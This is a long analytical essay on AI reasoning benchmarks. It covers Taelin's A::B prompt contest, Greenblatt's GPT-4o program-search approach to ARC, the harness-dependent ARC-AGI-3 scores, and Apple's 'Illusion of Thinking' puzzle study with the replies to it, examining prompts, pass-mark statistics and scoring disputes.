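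The verbosity probably made it work. A prompt that won a smaller second prize, also with Claude 3 Opus, shows why. The contestant choltha entered it and credited most of the design to another contestant, aniemerg. It makes the model number the symbols so that it can keep its place among near-identical items. The model then goes through the string pair by pair, writing whether anything changes and which symbols to carry into the next round. A typical line is "5. A# 6. #B is updated, +5. #B +6. A#". The next round starts from the carried symbols, and the model stops after a round with no changes. The prompt uses the full-state technique that Jojic and colleagues had published a year earlier, but with ten worked examples instead of one.

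The prompt also lists all 16 possible pairs of neighbours, although only four of them ever change. Listing the other 12 may help, because models tended to rewrite pairs they should have left alone. A commenter on the contest page, mateon1, found that the open-weight Mixtral models, given a different prompt, turned A# A# into many different things. In a quick trial of ten instances, the numbered prompt got 5 right with GPT-4 Turbo and all 10 with Claude 3 Opus. Luck alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so a contestant who had tested the prompt only on GPT-4 Turbo could easily have discarded one good enough to win.

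Other contestants changed the notation. The rules of A::B depend on which side of the letter the # is on, and a model's tokenizer may split a string like "A# #B" in awkward places. One Manifold trader suspected this, renamed the symbols to A, B, C and D, added some instructions, and saw GPT-4 make a single mistake. mmasias (2024), in *A::B prompting challenge*, reposted a prompt by paolobrasolin that has the model translate the puzzle into the letters A, B, Y and Z, solve it, and translate the result back. Lines giving the current state alternate with lines giving the next action.

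In *HVM Prompt #5*, written for Claude 3 Opus, janniks replaced every # with a musical note and every space with a shaded block, then cut the string into chunks of two symbols. The model applies the rules inside each chunk, shifts the boundaries by one place, and applies the rules again, so a pair split by a boundary in one round falls within a chunk in the next. The prompt ends by promising the model a $200 tip.

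An entry saved on Taelin's own account gives the rules as a Python function, which the model is supposed to simulate in writing. If run, the function would return every puzzle unchanged, because it splits the input into single characters and then searches for two-character symbols. A model that gets the right answer from this prompt must therefore be following the stated rules and the worked example rather than executing the code faithfully.

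While people were still failing, Reshetnikov (2024) posted Claude 3 Opus's explanation of the failures. It lists misidentified pairs and unnoticed mistakes as causes, and raises the possibility that the architecture isn't suited to the task. A model's account of its errors isn't good evidence of their cause, and this model later solved the puzzle. But the explanation includes a useful check. Every rule removes either two symbols or none, so a string that starts with an even number of symbols must have an even number after every step. Checking this would catch a single dropped symbol, but not a wrong swap.

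### Seven symbols, then twelve, then twenty

Taelin's first post had a seven-symbol example, the contest used 12 symbols, and the contest page already mentioned 20. He anticipated the complaint that he was moving the goalposts. He replied that the seven-symbol string was only an illustration, and it hadn't occurred to him that people would take it as the challenge. He apologised, called his original statement "absolutely wrong", and replaced the example in his definition of the puzzle with a blank that any instance could fill.

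He also argued that seven-symbol instances make a poor test because there are only about 16,000 of them, so a prompt could hold all the answers. But even at ten tokens for each instance and its answer, the list would take over 160,000 tokens, twenty times what his contest allowed.

The objection is that Taelin's readers had done what he asked. The post told them to show people "this prompt" and to try it, and the prompt ended with one specific string to compute. Anyone who got a model to compute that string had refuted the post as written. But Taelin was right that one solved example is weak evidence about the general problem, and his new test, with a dozen symbols and a stated pass mark, was much better than the original. He put that test in writing and accepted the result when he lost.

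The step to 20 is harder to defend. Before anyone had won, Taelin wrote that a win at 12 symbols wouldn't mean GPTs could solve the problem in general, and that no GPT would ever manage 20 without running code. So he didn't invent the higher bar after losing. But the prize was advertised as a reward for proving him wrong, and someone could win it without his having to give up his main claim. He said he had chosen 12 "in good faith", so that a solution would be possible.

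The puzzle is the same kind of task at 20 symbols as at 12, but the worst case grows from 36 steps to 100. To finish 90% of such worst cases without an uncorrected mistake, a model needs about 99.7% accuracy per step at 12 symbols and 99.9% at 20. That improvement is demanding because each step also involves copying a longer string, but it only requires a lower error rate. The proof that transformers can do serial work by writing out steps is also evidence against the idea that their architecture makes the task impossible.

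Output length was another obstacle, because Claude 3 Opus could write at most 4,096 tokens in a reply, while the rules allowed 32,000. The second-prize prompt used about 1,270 tokens per answer on 12-symbol instances. Longer strings need more rounds and more lines in each round, so the output grows roughly with the square of the length. An average 20-symbol answer would take about 3,500 tokens, and many of the harder ones would have exceeded the model's limit.

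Taelin's comparison with people has a similar weakness. He cited the Mathematical Tables Project, an American programme begun in the 1930s that employed people to calculate by hand, and wrote that its workers multiplied 20-digit numbers with over 99% success. Those workers followed worksheets that mathematicians had prepared, so they resemble a model with a carefully engineered prompt more than a 15-year-old seeing the puzzle for the first time. Taelin offered no test of how well 15-year-olds do on the puzzle.

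### The second prize and what a pass mark proves

The second prize was $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 instances, spread over the range of difficulty. Ten of 12 is 83% and 45 of 50 is 90%, so the two pass marks look fairly close. The chance of passing them is very different, as the binomial formula shows if every instance is equally hard:

| True success rate of the prompt | Chance of at least 10 of 12 | Chance of at least 45 of 50 |
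|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 56% | 5% |
| 90% | 89% | 62% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% |

A prompt that is right 80% of the time has a better than even chance of passing the short test but will nearly always fail the long one. Passing the long test is therefore decent evidence that a prompt's true success rate is above 80%. With the same confidence, passing the short test rules out only rates below about 56%. Even the long test isn't strong evidence for the "90%+" in the contest's title claim, because prompts somewhat below 90% still pass it fairly often.

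The long test also rejects some good entries. A prompt with a true success rate of exactly 90% fails it 38% of the time, and a contestant needs a true rate of about 95% to be reasonably sure of passing.

Taelin let people enter as many prompts as they liked, which weakens both tests. If 20 different prompts each had a true rate of 80%, the chance that at least one would get 45 of 50 on its own random instances would be about 63%. With the short test, three such prompts would have a 91% chance of at least one pass. A tester can guard against this by running the winning prompt again on fresh instances before announcing the result.

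The prize went to choltha, whose 12 instances cost $2.76 in fees for Claude 3 Opus. Another contestant, ismellpillows, reported solving 11 of 12 with the original GPT-4 for $1.85, which was cheaper and above the pass mark. ismellpillows had posted the hash five days earlier, but the test results came after the deadline, and choltha argued that this disqualified the entry. In reply, ismellpillows quoted the rule, which offered the prize for the cheapest prompt "among all submitted by Wednesday" and set no deadline for testing. On that wording, ismellpillows probably had the better case. But Taelin had already congratulated choltha, and ismellpillows dropped the matter, saying the money wasn't the point.

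Nobody in that exchange mentioned a further problem, the length of the prompt. The cost report lists 108,128 input tokens for 12 requests, or about 9,000 each, but the main contest limited prompts to 8,000. The rules didn't specify which model's tokenizer to use for the count, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

The hashes also caused problems. The winning prompt choltha revealed didn't match its hash, apparently because copying it out of a log had added or removed blank lines at the ends. For a while another contestant, GameDevGitHub, seemed to have the only valid entry from before the deadline, but conceded once choltha posted the raw text. ismellpillows had to warn anyone checking the other hash to include an empty line at the end of the file. Hashing a downloadable file instead of text pasted into a comment would have avoided most of these problems.

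Before that, Taelin had said the prize would go to IronChariot if nobody else revealed a prompt. IronChariot's entry got 8 of 12. One of its four misses was a wrong answer, and in the other three the model reached its 4,096-token limit before finishing. The rules counted an unfinished answer as a miss. That is reasonable for a prize, but someone using the score to judge the model's logic would want the two kinds of failure reported separately.

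Another entrant, who had used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, asked why the prompt failed when choltha ran it, and suggested that the test might have left out the problem tags described in the rules. This was a fair question, since a prompt may rely on those tags to find the input. But the entrant's example of a success was a string in which no symbols faced each other, so the right answer was to copy it. When asked for a harder example, the entrant sent a screenshot, and choltha noticed that ChatGPT had run its code interpreter. The entrant hadn't known that this was against the rules. ChatGPT could start the tool on its own, so a user could break the ban on code execution without meaning to.

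### The question about GPT-5

The Manifold market covers the part of Taelin's claim that the prize did not settle. Bettors predict whether GPT-5 can solve A::B puzzles of at least 20 symbols "with good consistency". The prompt must be the one from Taelin's first post with only the final string changed, and the model may not use tools. The market is void if OpenAI builds a code interpreter into GPT-5 that nobody can switch off.

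These terms are harder than the contest's because the strings are longer and the model gets the rules and one worked example instead of an engineered procedure. One trader bought YES because Opus had already solved the puzzle. Another replied that Opus had needed a specialised prompt, and that it would be surprising if GPT-5 had improved enough not to need one. The terms are looser than the contest's in that the market's creator decides what counts as good consistency, with no set pass mark or number of trials.

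The market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* stood at 78% in January 2025 and 79% in July. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. There seems to be no record of the market's final resolution or of a published trial of a current model on 20-symbol instances, although such a trial would take only an afternoon. The closest evidence is the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which GPT-5 managed over twenty times as many steps as a 20-symbol instance needs in the worst case. A running total is easier to track than a string whose symbols move and disappear, so the result doesn't settle the bet, but it does make Taelin's "never" look very unlikely to survive a proper test.

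## The ARC puzzles and whether a score belongs to the model or its scaffold

Taelin gave models the rules of A::B and tested whether they could follow them. In ARC, a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, the solver has to find the rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then makes the same change to a new grid. Here is a made-up example, much smaller than most real ones, in which digits stand for colours and a dot is an empty cell:

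```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. 2 .     . . .      4 . .     . . .      3 . .
. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  . . .      3 . 5  →  ?
. . .     . 2 .      . . 4     4 . 4      . . .
```

Coloured cells fall as far as they can, so the answer has an empty top row, a 3 at the left of the middle row, and a 3 and a 5 at the two ends of the bottom row. Turning the grid upside down would also explain the first example, but not the second, where the 4 in the bottom row stays where it is.

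Chollet designed ARC to resist memorisation. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a method that solved one may not work on the next. Finding the rule takes very little knowledge. Some puzzles are private, which keeps them out of training data. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's ARC contest, two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle.

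In a podcast interview in June 2024, Chollet said that even children could solve the puzzles but language models could not. He thought this was because the models stop changing once training ends and learn nothing from the problem they are given.

### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

That month Ryan Greenblatt (2024), who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered with an experiment in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. ("SoTA" means state of the art.) He asked GPT-4o for a Python program that would turn each example's input into its output, rather than for the answer grid itself, and then ran the program on an ordinary computer.

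GPT-4o couldn't read the colours from a picture of a grid larger than 12×12 and did so poorly even at 8×8, so Greenblatt supplemented the pictures with text. For puzzles in which the grid keeps its size, one version of the text labelled every cell with spreadsheet coordinates such as A7. Another listed the cells of each colour, grouped into connected shapes. A third shifted every shape to the same corner so that identical shapes had identical descriptions. Some prompts also listed the cells that had changed between input and output.

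The prompt then gave several worked examples, in which Greenblatt had written out by hand how to find the rule and turn it into code. Including pictures, the prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. He wrote separate prompts for puzzles in which the grid changes size. GPT-4o didn't follow the examples very well, and its answers were much shorter than intended.

For each puzzle he sampled about 5,000 programs, and a script ran them on the examples, whose correct outputs are known. In the made-up puzzle above, this would discard a program that turns the grid upside down. If few or no programs got all the examples right, the script picked the 12 that came closest and showed GPT-4o what each had produced and how that differed from the correct output. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revised programs.

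Finally, each program that passed every example produced an answer for the test grid, and the script submitted the three most common answers. This vote is needed because a wrong program can pass every example. For example, a program that colours only the bottom cell of each column containing any colour would solve both examples above but lose one of the two 3s in the test.

Greenblatt measured how much each component contributed:

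| What he used | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. At that rate, he estimated, the best prompt would need 100,000 programs to reach 50% without revision, and the first prompt would need 1.5 million. So about 3,000 revisions improved the score as much as some 95,000 further first attempts would have. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because the test had only 100 puzzles and each percentage point is a single puzzle.

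Greenblatt took about six days to build the method. He spent much of it writing examples, improving the text versions of the grids and testing changes to the method on the public training set. He also tested some changes on 100 puzzles from the harder public evaluation set, then measured the 50% on 100 others from it. The standard error was five points, so the true rate for the whole set could easily be 45% or 55%. On training puzzles he had held back, the method got 72%, where people get 85%.

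Greenblatt's claim to have reached the state of the art was mistaken. He had compared his 50% with an earlier system's 34%, which was its score on the private set. A commenter pointed out that the earlier system had scored 52% on the public evaluation set, slightly more than GPT-4o. Greenblatt endorsed the correction and wrote that he wouldn't have made the claim had he known. The earlier system may have been overfitted to the public puzzles, in which case its 52% would overstate its ability. It also used less than a thousandth of the computing power per puzzle. Another commenter said that GPT-4o's training data included the public puzzle files. Greenblatt thought this was very unlikely to explain much of the score but agreed that it was worth checking.

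### What GPT-4o contributed

Greenblatt argued that, given his result, at least one of three claims must be false: that scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, that picking the best of several thousand programs doesn't amount to learning, and that language models never learn while they are running. He rejected the third and concluded that GPT-4o had learned something from the examples in its prompt, though much less competently than a person would.

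He supported the second claim by arguing that selection works only if the right program is already among the candidates, and that thousands of random Python programs would almost never include it. A calculation supports this. Choosing one item out of 8,000 supplies at most 13 bits of information, as much as the answers to 13 yes-or-no questions. Specifying a program of even a few lines takes far more, and the rest had to come from GPT-4o and its prompt.

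The missing information could be a large stock of remembered code fragments that GPT-4o recombines until something fits, so finding the program doesn't show that it reasoned. Chollet held a similar view. In remarks that a commenter passed on, he classed the method as program synthesis, meaning a search through possible programs. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so a neural network directs the search to a promising area, and ordinary code checks each candidate exactly. Chollet called this combination neurosymbolic and had long argued that ARC would need something like it.

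Greenblatt replied that if a model with a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, it is not very interesting to say that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. Human programmers also do much worse without an interpreter. Another commenter answered that the claim was still meaningful, because a model that took the puzzles as prompts and replied with correct grids would refute it. That was a fair test, and OpenAI's o3 preview came close to passing it six months later. ARC Prize's *Results*, a page kept by the foundation that runs the ARC contests, lists several models scoring 98.5% on the original puzzles by November 2026.

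The two kinds of human help in Greenblatt's method deserve different amounts of credit for the score. Describing a grid in text makes the puzzle readable but does not help solve it. The handwritten examples give more help, because they show how to reason about this kind of puzzle, and Greenblatt chose them by testing them on ARC. He warned that elicitation could raise ARC scores a great deal without helping on more realistic tasks. He also thought that writing special prompts for many more categories of puzzle would somewhat defeat the point of the test.

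### A bet on what counts as GPT-4

Traders on Manifold had the same argument with play money at stake. The market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* would resolve YES if someone publicly demonstrated GPT-4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50% of the ARC questions that year. Lonis, who created the market, specified the public evaluation set. Greenblatt had used that set, so his result seemed likely to settle the market.

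Greenblatt scored exactly 50% after fixing a bug, down from 51% in an earlier run. The title required more than 50%, but the description required at least 50%. The current leaderboard required two answers per puzzle instead of three, and with two he scored 48%.

Most of the argument was about whether GPT-4 itself had solved ARC. The trader SashaPomirkovany would have accepted text versions of the grids, detailed instructions for different types of puzzle, and repeated tries with prompts that explained the model's mistakes. He wouldn't accept a script that produced thousands of prompts, ranked the results and built new prompts from the best ones. He thought Greenblatt's script had solved ARC with ChatGPT's help.

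That distinction is hard to maintain, since everything on his list of acceptable help is in Greenblatt's method, and much of the rest of the method is repetition and sorting. But he was probably right that most people would take the question to mean giving the model some puzzles and counting the correct answers.

Another trader, Sjeyua, replied that neither the script nor the model could have reached 50% alone, and at one point suggested a 75% resolution, which Manifold allows. The public leaderboard supports the first claim. GPT-4o alone scored 9% and the hybrid system scored 42%, and the script alone would score about zero. Most of the 42% therefore requires both parts, and no calculation can divide it between them.

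Lonis said that hybrid systems counted because ARC's public leaderboard accepted them, and decided to wait for that leaderboard to reach 50%. Some traders wanted the market cancelled. One objected that people had already bet because of an earlier statement that Greenblatt's approach would count. The recorded discussion ends without a ruling, with the price at 28%. Everyone in the discussion knew what Greenblatt's system had done, so the price mostly reflected traders' forecasts of the leaderboard and of Lonis's decision.

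### ARC-AGI-2 and a market about prize entries

ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection in the same format, came out in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten members of the public had tried each puzzle, and at least two had solved it.

Manifold's market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* avoided the trouble over hybrids by resolving on a single number, the score of the entry that won the contest's top prize. Entrants could build whatever scaffold they liked, but traders noted that an entry had to be open source and run on about $50 of computing. One trader confirmed to another that a good score from an AI company under other conditions wouldn't count.

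The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.0%, and the market resolved NO on December 5, 2025. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, ARC Prize reported a verified 54% that same day for a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refined its answers. Anyone who bet YES because they expected AI to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-2 that year therefore lost the bet even though their prediction was correct. One trader asked whether the market might be reopened for GPT-5.2. In a separate exchange about GPT-5, another asked what commercial models had to do with the market.

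Contest entries caught up quickly, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 round, with the winner scoring 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that keeps much of Greenblatt's method. Several independent agents write and test programs for each puzzle, then another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system runs an open model offline on four modest graphics cards and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

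### ARC-AGI-3 and two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

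Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI suspected the test setup, and in July it examined the play of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. First, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold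 dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both. It kept the reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which means summarising a long history and continuing from the summary. On the public games, Sol raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on this measure.

ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the Standard setup, where the model chooses what to write in visible notes and carries those notes forward. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and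 compacts long conversations.

Models from October and November show the same pattern. Their Standard figures come from Faisal, and the Adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 from ARC Prize, whose list doesn't give the setup but can hardly mean the Standard one:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
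| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by about eleven points in one column, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two in the other, so a buyer could conclude that either company has the better model. The Adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they barely separate these models any more.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models that all get the same minimal interface and must choose for themselves what to write down. It uses the Adapter score to measure how well a model does with the memory its maker designed for it.

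The Standard setup has the advantage of being the same for every model, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. But it may not suit every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, so the Standard setup takes away something they have learned to rely on. Removing that reasoning also makes the comparison with people less natural, because people remember between moves what they were trying to do.

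In the Standard setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but with reasoning set to "none" it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. Nobody seems to have explained why it did better with "none" than with low. With the Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including "none". If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the Adapter had no private reasoning to preserve, and the gain at that setting must come from the rest of the conversation history.

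The technology site TNW drew a stronger conclusion in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It observed that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. TNW was right to object to a widely repeated comparison, which it had printed itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different setups, and the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

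But the headline is exaggerated. In July, OpenAI gave Sol much the same help with memory by keeping its reasoning and compacting its history. Sol scored only 38.3%, on public games that seem to have been easier for it than the hidden ones, so most of the difference between that score and 99.9% must be due to the newer model. The Adapter also contains nothing about ARC's games. It uses features that any developer can switch on and that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. Greenblatt's prompts, by contrast, included guidance on how to approach ARC puzzles. Astra's 100% is therefore better evidence about Astra than the 50% was about GPT-4o, even though the choice of setup changed Astra's score by 30 points or more.

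Other scaffolds add tools as well as memory. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict patrol movements, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize advises treating such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

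Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents scaffold, against 30.16% in the official test, and described the difference as intelligence left on the table. Whether that is right depends on what the scaffold contains. If it only stores the history and runs the code that Opus writes, the ability was largely in the model. If the scaffold's author studied the games first and added advice on how to play them, part of the score belongs to the author. Running the same scaffold, unchanged, on games its author had never seen would help distinguish these cases.

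## Apple's puzzle tests and the replies to them

The argument over ARC was about how much credit the model deserved for a success, and in June 2025 a paper from Apple started a similar argument about blame for failures. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four old puzzles, making each one larger until the models failed, and suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers. A reply the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the test. Its author had meant it as a joke, and a chatbot had written most of it.

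People on both sides conflated three questions: whether the model knows a procedure for solving the puzzle, whether it can carry out that procedure for hundreds of moves without an error, and whether it chooses a sensible way to answer when the full list of moves would be absurdly long. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of one school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better, which suggests that the models' training data included the older problems. Puzzles also let testers raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules.

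| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ−1 moves |
| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty cell, by sliding forward or jumping over one opposing checker | (n+1)²−1 moves |
| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
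| Blocks world | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only top blocks | Grows roughly in line with n |

The boat in the river puzzle held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for anything larger.

The team mainly compared models with and without long reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek's R1 against its V3. They also ran some tests on OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each Claude or DeepSeek reply could run to 64,000 tokens, and the team aimed for 25 replies per model at each puzzle size. A program replayed every move. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible, but one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

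The team also filtered out replies in the wrong format, without reporting how many. This matters a little because one of the published scores, 18.2%, is impossible with 25 replies but would result from four successes out of 22.

### What Apple reported

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

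The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got larger, but began to use fewer near the point of collapse, even though they were well below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude.

In a third experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to execute it. Performance still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. They found this striking because working out a method should take more effort than following one.

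Length alone can't explain all the failures. Claude was nearly perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. It typically made its first mistake in the crossing by the fourth move. The paper suggests that large river crossings are rare on the web, so models had seen few of them in training.

In an excerpt from its reasoning, Claude fails an even smaller crossing, with two pairs. It sends the first pair over, brings that agent back, and then sends the second pair. This breaks the rule, because the first actor is now with the second agent while their own agent is on the other bank. Claude misses this, writes "Perfect!" and submits the answer. Output limits did not cause this mistake. Apple's prompt includes a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format, so Claude could have copied it.

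### How long a Hanoi answer is

To move n disks, a solver must move the n−1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, then move the n−1 smaller ones onto it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n−1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ−1. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the length of the answer.

Apple's prompt told models to write each move as "[disk, from peg, to peg]", which takes about ten tokens. Apple also asked for the complete list of moves in the final answer and, for any solution the model considered, in the thinking, so a model that obeyed would write the list at least twice.

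| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Tokens to list them twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model cannot write out the solution to the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi, however well it reasons. The 12-disk solution fits only if the model lists the moves once. Listing the moves once for the 15-disk puzzle, which Apple had counted among the failures, would take five times the limit. A score of zero with 13 or more disks is therefore not evidence of how well the model reasons.

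At eight disks, though, the answer takes up a twenty-fifth of the allowance, so the limit can't explain a collapse there, or at nine or ten disks.

In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten. Errors this early are good evidence against the output limit as the cause. They are weaker evidence of a failure to reason, because a model with a 1% chance of error on each move will, on average, make its first error around move 100 however long the puzzle is.

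### The reply that was a joke

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections: the answers were too long for the models' output limits, some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, and models could solve large Hanoi puzzles if allowed to answer with a program.

The first version of the objection about length wrongly assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far at every step, which would make the total number of tokens grow with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, six disks would need about 20,000 tokens and seven about 82,000, so the limit would fall almost exactly where the models collapsed. Commenters pointed out the error, and the corrected version states that the collapse comes well before the limit. It also notes that the first version stated five tokens per move but used ten in its calculations.

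The remaining objection is that models stop early to avoid a long answer. The evidence is a reply captured by a Twitter user, in which a model solving Hanoi wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Testers should count such replies separately from wrong moves. But one reply doesn't show how often this happened in Apple's experiment, and the early wrong moves suggest that it wasn't the main problem.

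The objection about river crossings is right. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple scored models as failing these cases. Lawsen also says that models got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzle was impossible, but cites no response in which a model did so.

Shojaee and colleagues withdrew the crossings with six or more pairs. They explained that the best boat size changes to four at that point, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". This is an indirect way of saying that the withdrawn puzzles can't be solved. Their stronger point is that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

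To test the third objection, Lawsen asked four models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens but gives no exact figures, and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for proper statistics. The comment calls these "the same models" as Apple's, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both studies.

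A smaller complaint concerns the blocks world prompt, which Lawsen quotes as asking for the "minimum" sequence of moves, a much harder problem than finding any sequence that works. The later version of Apple's paper prints the prompt without "minimum" but still describes the puzzle's aim as finding the minimum number of moves. It is hard to tell which wording the models got.

Lawsen thanks Claude Opus in the comment for "doing the bulk of the writing". Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and spotted the impossible crossings. Claude was listed as lead author until the preprint server's rules forced its removal. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had described the paper as a joke full of errors and its spread as "kind of scary". To explain why people missed the joke, Lawsen said a researcher had told him that conference reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about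 that quality (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

Although the comment was a joke, papers from 2025 and 2026 cite it as an ordinary rebuttal. Shin (2025), in a write-up of a machine-learning journal club, presented it as work by Anthropic researchers and had to publish a correction. The comment's origin as a joke doesn't affect its point about the river crossings, which anyone can check, but it is a reason not to rely on the Lua result, for which the comment is the only evidence.

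### What happened when someone reran the tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing experiments with changes meant to remove the disputed flaws. They tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials at each puzzle size.

For Hanoi, they asked for only a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached, so no reply came near the output limit. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Ten trials are too few to rule out an occasional success, but the failures clearly didn't depend on having to write one very long answer.

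They also had two copies of Gemini take turns and discuss the moves, which made the results worse. The pair struggled from four disks onwards. In most trials the two copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without making progress.

For the river-crossing puzzle, they tested only solvable versions. The puzzle can be solved with up to three pairs if the boat holds two people, up to five pairs if it holds three, and any number if it holds four. Gemini solved the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed, and it reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

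The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that holds four makes this a far easier kind of puzzle than the crossings Apple used. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays beside their own agent throughout, so the safety rule never comes into play. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. It is still useful to know that Gemini could find an easy pattern and keep it up for about 200 moves.

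Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four pairs, and especially five, and a boat that holds three. Few sequences of moves solve these crossings, and the solver has to split up pairs and reunite them in the right order. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also write that crossings with more than five pairs and the same boat have more solutions and are easier, but by their own rule those crossings have no solution.

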